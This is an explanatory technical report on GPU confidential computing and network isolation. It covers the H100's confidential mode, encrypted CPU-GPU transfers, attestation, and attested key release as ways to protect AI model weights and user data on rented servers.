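# GPU confidential computing and network isolation in AI security

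## What is a GPU enclave, and what is network isolation?

A GPU enclave is a protected area of a server where an AI model can run, designed so that the server's owner cannot read the model or the data it processes. It combines a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, with a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the main processor (the CPU) encrypts. The virtual machine sends work to the GPU, which runs in a mode that closes its memory to the rest of the machine. Engineers call the general technique confidential computing. Network isolation is an older and more familiar control that restricts which systems can exchange data with a workload. It can range from a few firewall rules to a network with no outside connection.

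### A proprietary model on a rented server

Suppose a developer serves its proprietary model from a rented eight-GPU server in another company's data centre, and users send it private data, such as a hospital's patient notes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls the three parties the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. The model owner wants to protect the weights, the model's billions of learned numbers, because anyone who copies them has the model. The data owner wants to protect the prompts and answers. The service provider wants to be able to tell both that it cannot read the weights, prompts or answers.

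An ordinary server holds a model's weights and users' prompts in readable form while the model runs. The weights are encrypted on disk, but the serving software decrypts them into the server's main memory. Prompts arrive over an encrypted connection, and the serving software decrypts them into main memory too, because it needs the text. Both then cross PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPUs, in readable form and are stored in the GPUs' own memory. If the model is too large for one GPU, the developer splits it across several, and intermediate results also pass over NVLink, a faster link between GPUs. The answer returns by the same route.

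Whoever controls a server's basic software can read the data being processed on it. In this report, "the host" means the firmware, the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the administrators who run them. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a similar commercial service, states that an infrastructure provider without confidential computing can read anything in host memory. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's server processors, lists software bugs and stray crash dumps alongside malicious insiders as causes of leaks, and adds that such leaks often go unnoticed. Physical access to the server allows further attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on the memory and PCIe wiring.

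### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sit on a disk, data in transit cross a network, and data in use lie in memory while a program works on them. Disk and connection encryption routinely protect the first two, for example when a drive is stolen or a cable is tapped. Neither protects data in use on a rented server, because the software has to decrypt data before computing on them. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, calls the protection of data in use "the new frontier". *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST, describes the same gap for AI models that run in the cloud.

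Data normally can't stay encrypted while a neural network runs, because the hardware multiplies inputs by weights at each layer and needs the actual numbers to do so. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

Confidential computing instead leaves data readable to the chip that processes them and tries to block all other access. The common phrase "encrypting data in use" is therefore slightly imprecise. A CPU with this feature decrypts data as they enter the chip and computes on the plain values, while the copy in the memory modules outside stays encrypted. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, treats the technique as a complement to the two older kinds of encryption. The agency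 warns of vulnerabilities and missing security certifications but still rates it a significant extra layer of defence.

### The confidential virtual machine

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines rather than whole physical servers. A program called a hypervisor divides one server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor allocates processor time and memory among them, and on traditional CPUs it can read any memory it manages.

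An ordinary virtual machine's hypervisor has full access to the machine's memory, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel. The hypervisor is therefore part of the customer's trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. If an intruder takes over the hypervisor, the customer has no protection left.

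A confidential virtual machine removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base by letting it manage the virtual machine's memory without being able to read the data there. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, has shipped in server processors since early 2021. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains that the processor gives each virtual machine its own random encryption key at startup. The memory controller then encrypts data the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back, so the hypervisor can access only ciphertext.

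Even with encryption, a hostile hypervisor could corrupt the memory, or put back an old encrypted copy so that the virtual machine works from stale data. To prevent this, the processor keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, recording what may write to that page. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a virtual machine, the processor raises a fault.

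Intel's TDX has the same goal but divides the work differently. A piece of Intel software, the TDX module, runs in a special processor mode that shields it from the hypervisor. The hypervisor must call this module to create a confidential virtual machine or give it memory, and the module programs the encryption keys into the hardware. In both designs, the hypervisor still controls whether the virtual machine runs, so the host can shut it down at any time. Swidowski and colleagues note that availability is not among TDX's security goals.

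This arrangement shrinks the trusted computing base, but the base still includes the CPU, its firmware and all the software inside the virtual machine. Cohere's list for its own service also includes the GPU and its firmware, an Intel service that checks the hardware's credentials, and the tools that build the virtual machine's image. Some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so customers cannot inspect it. New features enlarge the base. The TDX module gained 34,862 lines of code between versions 1.0 and 1.5, as Intel added the ability to move a running virtual machine between servers and to nest one virtual machine inside another.

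### Why the GPU needs protection of its own

Devices such as disks, network cards and GPUs usually use direct memory access, which lets them read and write main memory without involving the CPU. A confidential virtual machine cannot give them unrestricted access to its memory, because the host may control them. It therefore divides its memory into private pages, which devices cannot access, and shared pages, which both devices and the host can read. To send data out, the virtual machine encrypts it and copies it into a staging buffer in shared memory, where the device reads it.

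That is enough for a disk or a network card, which can store or forward encrypted data without a key. But a GPU has to compute on what it receives. As Gu and colleagues explain, the code and data must end up unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and they get there over a PCIe link that an attacker in control of the host can watch or tamper with. If the developer rents a confidential virtual machine and attaches an ordinary GPU to it, the weights are safe from the hypervisor while they are in private memory, but they then cross PCIe unencrypted to a device whose memory the host can access.

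*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes a program that multiplies two matrices on a GPU while running inside a CPU enclave, an area that the CPU protects from the operating system. An attacker with privileged access to the server can still recover both matrices and the result. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, normally runs outside the enclave and decides which program can use which part of the GPU's memory. Virtual machines alone do not solve the problem, because the hypervisor controls which virtual machine a device is assigned to.

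Closing the gap requires a GPU that keeps the host out of its memory and holds keys for an encrypted channel across PCIe. The developer also needs attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies it and what it has loaded. Otherwise, the host could substitute a fake GPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from the manufacturer, states that the system also needs a CPU with TDX, SEV-SNP or the equivalent from Arm. Protection on the CPU side matters just as much because the virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has the authority to configure the GPU.

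### From research designs to the H100

Researchers designed the GPU's half before any manufacturer sold it. One design, Graviton, required changing the GPU itself. The GPU's command processor, the unit that receives instructions from the driver, would track who owned each piece of GPU memory and deny the driver direct access to it. No such chip existed, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new features on ordinary NVIDIA cards and measured overheads of 17 to 33 percent.

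A year later, *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed HIX, a design that changes the CPU and the PCIe link but not the GPU, and moves the driver into an enclave on the CPU. The paper uses "GPU enclave" to mean only that driver process, which is narrower than the pairing of GPU and virtual machine. In an emulated machine with a real GPU attached, HIX reduced speed by 26 percent on average. Because it leaves the GPU unchanged, HIX does not protect against someone who physically taps the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

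Unlike outside researchers, NVIDIA could alter its commercial GPUs. Its H100 became the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, in early access from July 2023. In April 2024 NVIDIA opened the feature to general use, but only for virtual machines with a single GPU, and the rented server has eight. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil and Venice among the companies that offer confidential use of AI models in production.

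### From firewall rules to full disconnection

Forms of network isolation differ mainly in how much traffic they still allow. The mildest is segmentation, in which an operator divides a network into zones and uses firewalls to allow only listed connections between them. For example, the rented server can accept requests from the user-facing gateway but nothing from the laptops in the developer's office.

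Egress control restricts a server's outgoing traffic, including which destinations it may contact, what data it may send them, and how much. Limiting the amount is useful in AI because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending a complete copy over a link capped at 10 megabits per second would take a little more than nine days. A prompt of a few kilobytes would take milliseconds. A cap on volume therefore protects the developer's weights far more than the hospital's prompts.

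One-way links are stricter. A data diode is hardware that carries signals in one direction only. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An operator can use one to send logs out of a protected network without opening a path in, or to load files without opening a path out. A chat service needs traffic in both directions, so a single diode cannot carry it.

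Full disconnection, often called an air gap, means staff must carry data in and out on physical media. This can suit a developer who studies an unreleased model in a closed laboratory. It does not work for the rented server described earlier, whose users are elsewhere, unless the developer brings them onto the same closed network.

All these measures depend on whoever runs the network equipment. The data-centre company runs the equipment around the rented server, so its firewalls can protect the developer from outsiders but do little to protect it from the company's own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume in their threat model (the statement of which attackers a protection should withstand) that the attacker completely controls the network and every machine around the enclave. Their reference design still restricts traffic. The enclave can communicate only through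 one predefined tunnel to the host, and they warn against making the list of services it may contact too broad.

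## How does a GPU shut out a compromised host?

NVIDIA designed the H100's confidential mode for a server that an attacker already controls. The GPU starts from firmware that the host cannot forge, and it locks its memory before the host can access it. It then sets up encryption keys with the confidential virtual machine, over a link that the host may be monitoring, to protect the data they exchange afterward.

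### The threat model

Gu and colleagues describe an attacker with almost complete control of the server. This attacker may run the boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may have physical access to the machine. The attacker can record or change anything that crosses the PCIe link. They can also try to install altered firmware on the GPU, reassign it to another virtual machine, or unplug it and plug it back in.

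NVIDIA promises confidentiality and integrity against a compromised host, which should be unable to read or alter the code and data in the enclave. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say the protection also covers "basic physical attacks". Their main example is an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a component and its socket to watch or alter the traffic. An interposer on the PCIe link should capture only ciphertext. Protection for the server's main memory modules depends on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption, not on the GPU. The threat model also includes replay attacks, in which the attacker resends an old message, and rollback attacks, in which the attacker restores outdated software.

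NVIDIA does not promise availability. As with any confidential virtual machine, the host can still stop the work, for example by cutting the GPU's power. This should not expose any data, because the hypervisor cannot read the hardware slots that hold the encryption keys, and the GPU destroys its keys at every reset.

NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of cutting open the chip's package to probe the wires between the processor and its memory, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The exclusion matters for the H100 because the memory inside that package holds weights and prompts unencrypted.

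This protection also depends on how the operator sets up the system. NVIDIA's current documentation states that a confidential virtual machine isolates a workload from privileged host software "subject to the required deployment controls". It also describes a different arrangement for AI labs that run their own software on a dedicated server. In that arrangement, the lab trusts its own host software and administrators but not the company that owns the building and hardware, so it has no protection if its own hypervisor is compromised.

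### Reset and secure boot

The host decides whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and either the hypervisor or the server's management controller, a separate small computer that technicians use for remote maintenance, can change it. A hostile host can therefore leave the protection off, but it cannot hide this, because the GPU records its mode in the signed attestation report. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a change of mode takes effect only after the GPU is reset.

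The reset begins by erasing the last user's data. Nertney describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has overwritten it. Without the lock, an attacker could reset the GPU in the middle of a job and read leftover weights before they were erased. The firmware also clears the registers and the small memories on the chip. It then configures a firewall before switching on the PCIe connection, so the host can never reach the memory while it is unguarded.

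All of this depends on the firmware being genuine, and some of that firmware arrives through memory the host can alter. The H100 has several small control processors besides its arithmetic cores. The first to run is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the server's CPU. Its first instructions come from read-only memory inside the chip. Some boards also have an external security chip that starts earlier. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically...* (2024), a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an NVIDIA engineer said that the external chip and the FSP's read-only code both check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

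The next stage comes from the driver in the virtual machine. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the exchange for the H100's generation of GPUs, called Hopper, and for its successor, Blackwell:

1. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up. It then sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a firmware image, a hash of the image (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the image changes) and a digital signature.
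2. The FSP checks the signature. If it is valid, the FSP runs the image, a small loader program.
3. The loader checks and starts a much larger program on another control processor, the GPU System Processor, or GSP. This program manages the GPU from then on.

The driver has to place these images in shared memory, where the host can overwrite them. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the loader out of shared memory and then verifies it, and the loader does the same with the larger program. Copying first prevents the host from swapping an image after it is checked but before it runs. The host can still tamper with an image before it is copied, but then the check fails and the GPU does not start.

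A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw has a valid signature too. The relying party therefore has to use the attestation report to check which version is running.

### Closing the memory and the registers

The CPU normally controls a GPU through windows in the CPU's address space. When software reads or writes an address in one of these windows, the request goes over PCIe to the GPU. One window leads to the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings and status, and others lead to the GPU's memory. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator on the host can use the memory windows to read a customer's data directly.

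In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes protected, and NVIDIA calls this part the Compute Protected Region. The PCIe firewall blocks the CPU from all of it, and a similar firewall on NVLink blocks other GPUs. A small part of the memory stays open, and the GPU uses it for command buffers and transfers that are already encrypted.

The hardware must also stop programs running on the GPU from carrying data out of protected memory. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access anything outside it causes a memory fault. The copy engines, which move blocks of data in and out of the GPU, can still access memory outside the protected part, but the hardware makes them encrypt whatever they move out. A faulty or malicious program on the compute cores therefore cannot simply write the weights to shared memory.

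The control registers are harder to close off, because the host needs a few of them for jobs such as resetting the GPU. NVIDIA uses a filter that leaves a limited set accessible and hides the rest. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so Gu and colleagues tested the filter from outside with a program that acts like an attacker on the host. It reads the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. They ran it once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode.

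| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Roughly 333,000 reads returned a value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. The filter also makes the window harder to explore, because a zero could mean either that a register is hidden or that nothing exists at that address.

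The scan shows that the filter works broadly as NVIDIA describes it, but it cannot show that the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless. Using NVIDIA's open-source code, Gu and colleagues could identify the purpose of only a few registers. One that the host can still see gives the driver the location of the GPU's latest memory-fault report, and that location reveals little. The program only read the registers, so its results do not show which ones the host can still write to. Gu and colleagues have asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

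The GPU has other openings besides PCIe. The management controller can normally query the GPU in detail and update its firmware, but in confidential mode it gets only basic health information. The GPU also disables JTAG, a standard hardware debugging connection, and the performance counters, which record how busy its parts are and could let an attacker infer what a program is doing. Developers need the counters to tune their code, so NVIDIA provides a separate development mode that turns the counters back on. Attestation identifies a GPU in that mode, and a customer should not send it real data.

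### A shared secret and 44 keys

With its memory closed, the GPU can exchange messages with the virtual machine only through places the host can read. The two sides need keys that the host does not have, and they have to agree on them over that same link. They use SPDM, an industry protocol that lets a device identify itself and set up an encrypted session. The driver in the virtual machine opens the session, and the GSP responds.

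The session uses a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. A host that records both messages cannot feasibly compute this result without *a* or *b*.

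A host that alters the messages is more dangerous, because it could impersonate the GPU in one exchange with the driver, impersonate the driver in another with the GPU, and read everything they send each other. The driver can rule this out only if the GPU proves its identity with a key the host does not hold. Providing that proof is one purpose of attestation.

Both sides use the shared result as a master secret from which they derive their working keys. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on the H100. Most belong to the copy engines, and the rest belong to the GSP and to SEC2, a security processor that checks and decrypts what the virtual machine sends it.

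| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers for the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from drivers and applications | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, such as model weights | 32 |

The 32 copy-engine keys come from eight engines, two directions and two privilege levels (8 × 2 × 2). The privilege levels separate ordinary applications from the operating system's drivers. Because each direction has its own key, decryption fails if the host takes a message that the virtual machine sent to the GPU and sends it back as though it were a reply.

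The GPU accepts only one such session per reset. If the driver unloads, the keys are lost, and the GPU stays locked until the next reset wipes it. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle. The same rule protects the developer if the host reassigns the GPU to another virtual machine, because the new virtual machine receives an empty GPU. The GPU also will not run any application until the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after successful attestation.

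### One block of weights, there and back

Suppose the developer's serving software has loaded a block of model weights into the virtual machine's private memory and now needs it on the GPU. The block travels through a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer:

1. Inside the virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver software encrypts the block with a copy-engine key for data going to the GPU.
2. It puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer, in shared memory.
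3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes the weights to protected GPU memory.

The compute engines can then use the weights at full speed. When they produce a result, the copy engine encrypts it with the key for the opposite direction and writes it to a staging buffer. The driver software copies the result into private memory, checks it and decrypts it. The host can read the staging buffer at any time, but the buffer contains only ciphertext. The host can still detect the transfer and its approximate size.

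The encryption method is AES-GCM, a widely used standard, with 256-bit keys. At its core is the AES cipher, which turns 16 bytes of input into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. AES-GCM does not run the weights themselves through the cipher. It runs a counter through it and combines the output with the weights:

*C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ i+1)*

Here *P_i* is the *i*-th 16-byte piece of the block, *C_i* is the corresponding piece of ciphertext, and *K* is the key. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive or, which flips each bit of one number wherever the other has a 1, and ‖ joins two values end to end. *IV*, the initialisation vector, is a 96-bit number that changes with every message. The receiver computes the same AES output and combines it with the ciphertext by exclusive or, which cancels the first application and restores the weights.

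Encryption of this kind hides the weights but does not prevent tampering. If the host flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights, so an attacker could change the sign of a number without learning its value. AES-GCM therefore adds an authentication tag, a short value that the sender computes from the key, the initialisation vector and the entire ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. If even one bit has changed, the tags do not match and the receiver rejects the message. Without the key, the host cannot produce a valid tag for an altered block.

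Both sides count messages to prevent replays, which the tag alone would not stop because an old message still has a valid tag. Suppose the driver sends a block using initialisation vector 7. The copy engine decrypts it with 7 and moves on to 8. If the host delivers the same block again, the copy engine uses 8, ignoring any number the host attaches, so the tag no longer matches and the engine rejects the block. The same thing happens if the host drops a message or delivers two in the wrong order. The host can halt the work this way, which the threat model allows, but it cannot make the GPU accept stale weights as new ones.

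Changing the initialisation vector also keeps the encryption itself secure. If the sender used the same key and vector for two different blocks, the AES output would be identical for both. The host could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out that output and learn exactly where the blocks differ. So the sender must never repeat a vector with the same key, and it needs a new key before the vectors run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2^96 − 1 messages and say that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically.

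In release notes for its driver software, NVIDIA (2025) treats running out of initialization vectors as a practical problem. Presumably part of the 96 bits is fixed and only the remainder counts up, since a full 96-bit counter would last for more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. In that release, some configurations did not support key replacement, including the mode that joins eight H100s. When the vectors ran out in those configurations, transfers failed, the application crashed, and the operator had to restart the virtual machine to obtain new keys.

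### Signed commands and erased memory

A GPU also receives commands, such as which program to run and which data to copy where. A host that could change them might corrupt a model's answers without reading its weights. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes commands to memory it shares with the GPU, which reads them from there. In confidential mode, that memory is exposed to the host, so the commands need protection too.

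Some commands are signed but not encrypted. The driver computes an HMAC, a fingerprint of the commands that depends on a secret key, and sends it with them. SEC2 recomputes the fingerprint and runs the commands only if it matches. The host can read these commands but cannot change them without being detected. Gu and colleagues found that the driver uses this method at start-up for a fixed set of instructions that contain no secrets.

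The driver that moves data between CPU and GPU memory uses these signed instructions to create 16 launch channels, whose command queues lie inside protected GPU memory. It needs the instructions because the virtual machine cannot write to protected memory, so something inside the GPU has to put the first queue there. Once the channels exist, the driver encrypts each list of commands and leaves it in shared memory. A launch channel decrypts the list into protected memory and runs it. When the work is finished, the GPU sends back an encrypted signal.

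The driver encrypts the contents of each management command for the GSP and places it in a shared queue. The GSP decrypts the command and encrypts its reply. The host can still read some of the information around these commands, including their positions in the queue.

Data must also be erased from protected memory when a program no longer needs it. When the driver frees GPU memory, it writes commands to fill the area with zeros, signs them with a key reserved for this purpose and sends them to SEC2. SEC2 checks the signature before it erases anything, so the host cannot shorten the list of commands or point it at a different area. The driver splits large areas into chunks, and SEC2 reports after each one. After the last chunk, the hardware flushes its caches, the small fast memories that might still hold copies. An ordinary GPU erases memory with a copy engine, but NVIDIA uses SEC2 in confidential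 mode, probably because it can verify signed commands.

SEC2 can decrypt and verify, but it cannot encrypt. There are no keys for messages from SEC2 to the virtual machine, and SEC2 reports completed erasures in unprotected messages. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way.

### Readable data inside the package

Unlike a CPU running a confidential virtual machine, the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Data arrives encrypted, but the copy engine decrypts it before writing it to protected GPU memory, where it stays unencrypted until the GPU erases it.

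Nertney gives two reasons for leaving the H100's memory unencrypted. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker has no socket in which to fit an interposer. And without encryption, the GPU can calculate and access its memory as fast in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. The reasoning is sound for attackers with common tools, but anyone who gets past the firewall, or manages to probe the wires inside the package, can read the weights unencrypted.

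The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, by contrast, has its memory outside the GPU package. It encrypts traffic between the GPU and the memory chips, according to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Some of these mechanisms are better documented than others. NVIDIA's white papers describe the goals, the firewall and the general route through the staging buffer. The Linux kernel documentation covers secure boot in some detail. NVIDIA has also published the source code of two drivers, one that controls the GPU and one that manages shared memory. Gu and colleagues modified both drivers to log their activity, and used this to observe how keys are used, the launch channels and the erasure commands on a real H100.

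Gu and colleagues had to infer much of what happens inside the GPU because its firmware is closed. They worked out SEC2's role by comparing the drivers' behaviour with NVIDIA's patents. The sources disagree about which processor does what. They note that, according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, while the patents assign both jobs to SEC2. The NVIDIA engineer on the developer forum said that part of the GSP signs the attestation messages. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable as long as NVIDIA's firmware is sound, but outsiders cannot inspect the firmware to check.

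The largest gap concerns CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on its GPUs. AI software uses CUDA to copy weights and prompts to the GPU and to start calculations, and the part that handles these jobs is closed source. Gu and colleagues wrote a small test program and replaced the encryption library that CUDA calls with a version that logged every use. They saw CUDA fetch the application-level keys for the copy engines and SEC2, which fits the route described above. They could not follow the data any further, and they call their account of this step "reasoned speculation". They assessed six transfer paths and rated confidentiality and integrity as unknown only for CUDA, which carries the developer's weights and the hospital's patient notes.

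## How can the owner of a model or of data check that the enclave is genuine?

Before the developer releases its weights to the rented server, or the hospital sends it a patient note, each needs evidence that the server has a real GPU running in confidential mode. Neither can inspect the machine, so they depend on attestation, the hardware's signed report on itself and what it has loaded. The relying party, which is the one about to hand over data or keys, checks this report first. The GPU and the CPU produce separate reports, and a careful relying party asks for both.

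### The GPU's key and its certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses inside each H100. Nobody can change it afterwards, and the host cannot access it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

When the GPU starts, it mixes the fused secret with measurements (hashes) of its firmware and derives a second key pair from the result. It signs its reports with the private half of this pair, the attestation key, and certifies the public half with the device identity key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

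Gu and colleagues extracted the H100's full chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU, with its device identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | The driver | NVIDIA's authority for the GPU model |
| Model | The driver | NVIDIA's root authority |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root authority |

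The verifier, the program that does the checking, usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It uses its own root certificate instead of the one in the chain it receives, because no higher authority can confirm a root. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a complete forged chain, including the root.

The whole check runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
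2. It collects the certificates and checks each signature up to the root. It also asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, for instance because a key has leaked.
3. It obtains the report, checks the signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the nonce. An old report would contain a different one.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. These come in signed files with a certificate chain of their own.
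5. It compares the report's 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of one component or setting, with the reference values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

Old firmware with a known flaw can pass the fourth step, because the verifier fetches reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, and the old firmware matches them. Unless NVIDIA has revoked those values, the relying party can reject such firmware only by setting a minimum version in its own rules.

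### The processor's report on the virtual machine

The owner also needs a report from the CPU, because the GPU's report does not cover the software that drives the GPU. The serving program, the driver and the virtual machine's copies of the session keys are all on the CPU side.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with Intel TDX. The TDX module gives the virtual machine a report with measurements of what the machine loaded at start-up. A separate protected program on the server, the Quoting Enclave, signs the report with a key that Intel has certified, producing a "quote". The owner checks the signature against certificates from Intel's online service and compares the measurements with the expected values. On AMD processors, security firmware inside the chip signs the report. It derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the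 firmware version, so a firmware update changes the key.

The developer needs both reports. If it checked only the GPU, the host could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and read the weights there. If it checked only the CPU, the host could attach a GPU with its protection switched off.

Two genuine reports could also come from two different servers, so the relying party has to bind them together. Intel's and AMD's reports both contain a free field, usually called report data, that software in the virtual machine can fill with any value before the hardware signs the report. To bind the reports, the relying party can send a single nonce, which the software passes to the GPU. The software then puts a hash of the nonce and the GPU's report in the free field. The CPU's measurements identify that software, so the relying party can check that it is a version that gets the GPU's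 report over its own encrypted session rather than accepting one from the host.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer can now put its weights on the rented server without trusting the company that owns it. It encrypts them first and keeps the decryption key in a key service, which hands the key over only after successful attestation. EnclaveX, the platform that Schambach and colleagues built, works this way for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H200:

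1. The developer writes a policy listing what it will accept. The key service runs in an enclave of its own, so the developer attests the service before giving it the policy.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts. A module in its operating system collects the GPU's report and sends it to the key service with the CPU's.
3. The service checks both reports against the policy and marks that virtual machine and its GPU as attested. The policy names one particular virtual machine, so the host cannot start a second copy and obtain the key for that as well.
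4. The module hashes the serving program, signs the hash and sends it to the service. If the hash matches the policy, the service sends the decryption key.
5. The serving program decrypts the weights in private memory and loads them onto the GPU.

The fourth step addresses a gap that many cloud customers could overlook. Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage programs across servers, lets an administrator open a command line inside a running workload. With this permission, an administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine without defeating any hardware protection. EnclaveX therefore gives the key to the attested program rather than the whole machine, and disables the functions that would copy the program's memory to a file. This protection depends on the virtual machine's operating system, because TDX protects the machine from the host but doesn't protect programs inside it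 from each other.

A policy can fail by leaving something out:

| What the policy should require | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Minimum firmware versions for the CPU and GPU | The host loads an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw |
| Confidential mode on, and debug and development modes off | The host uses debugging functions to read memory, or performance counters to infer what a program is doing |
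| The exact hash of the software image | The host starts its own program in a genuine enclave and receives the key |
| A fresh nonce and a link between the two reports | The host presents an old report, or one from another server |

The exact hash is hard to enforce. Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems, generates policies for this automatically. In August 2026 the company disclosed that these policies did not detect every substituted image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaw as critical.

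### What a valid report does not prove

Remote attestation lets the owner of a workload check its initial state and authenticate the hardware, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in confidential virtual machines. The start-up measurements do not change if an attacker later breaks in through a bug in the serving software. A hash identifies a program but does not show whether it is secure, so a program that has such a bug, or that writes every prompt to an unencrypted log, can still pass attestation.

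A standard report also does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A genuine H100 in an attacker's garage passes the same checks as one in a guarded data centre. Researchers with physical access have obtained usable reports by tapping memory hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation the machine belongs to, so that a hospital could refuse any server that does not belong to a company on its trusted list. The hospital would then rely partly on the operator again, at least for the physical security of its buildings.

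### The manufacturers as signers

Attestation moves trust from the data-centre company to the chip manufacturers. Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a piece of software as a genuine H100, and the verifier would accept it. Intel's and AMD's keys carry the same risk for CPUs. The developer cannot remove this dependence, because only NVIDIA can confirm which secret it burned into a chip.

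NVIDIA also supplies the firmware and the reference values for it. A match therefore shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released, but not that this closed firmware is safe.

The developer also depends on the online services being available. If NVIDIA's revocation service is unreachable when the rented server restarts, the developer must either keep the model offline or accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA might have revoked. A spokesperson for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, quoted by Sardar and colleagues, said that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements for digital sovereignty, and mentioned dependence on outside identity and key-management services.

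The relying party can do more to check the software image. The developer built the image and knows its hash, but the hospital can't learn from the hash what the software does. If the developer publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, anyone can compile it and see whether they get the same hash. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can then read the code that will handle the patient notes. Apple takes a related approach with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its devices on Apple's own servers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple publishes every production build to a public log, and that users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. A public log also makes it difficult to give one customer a special version without leaving a trace.

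### A genuine report from the wrong machine

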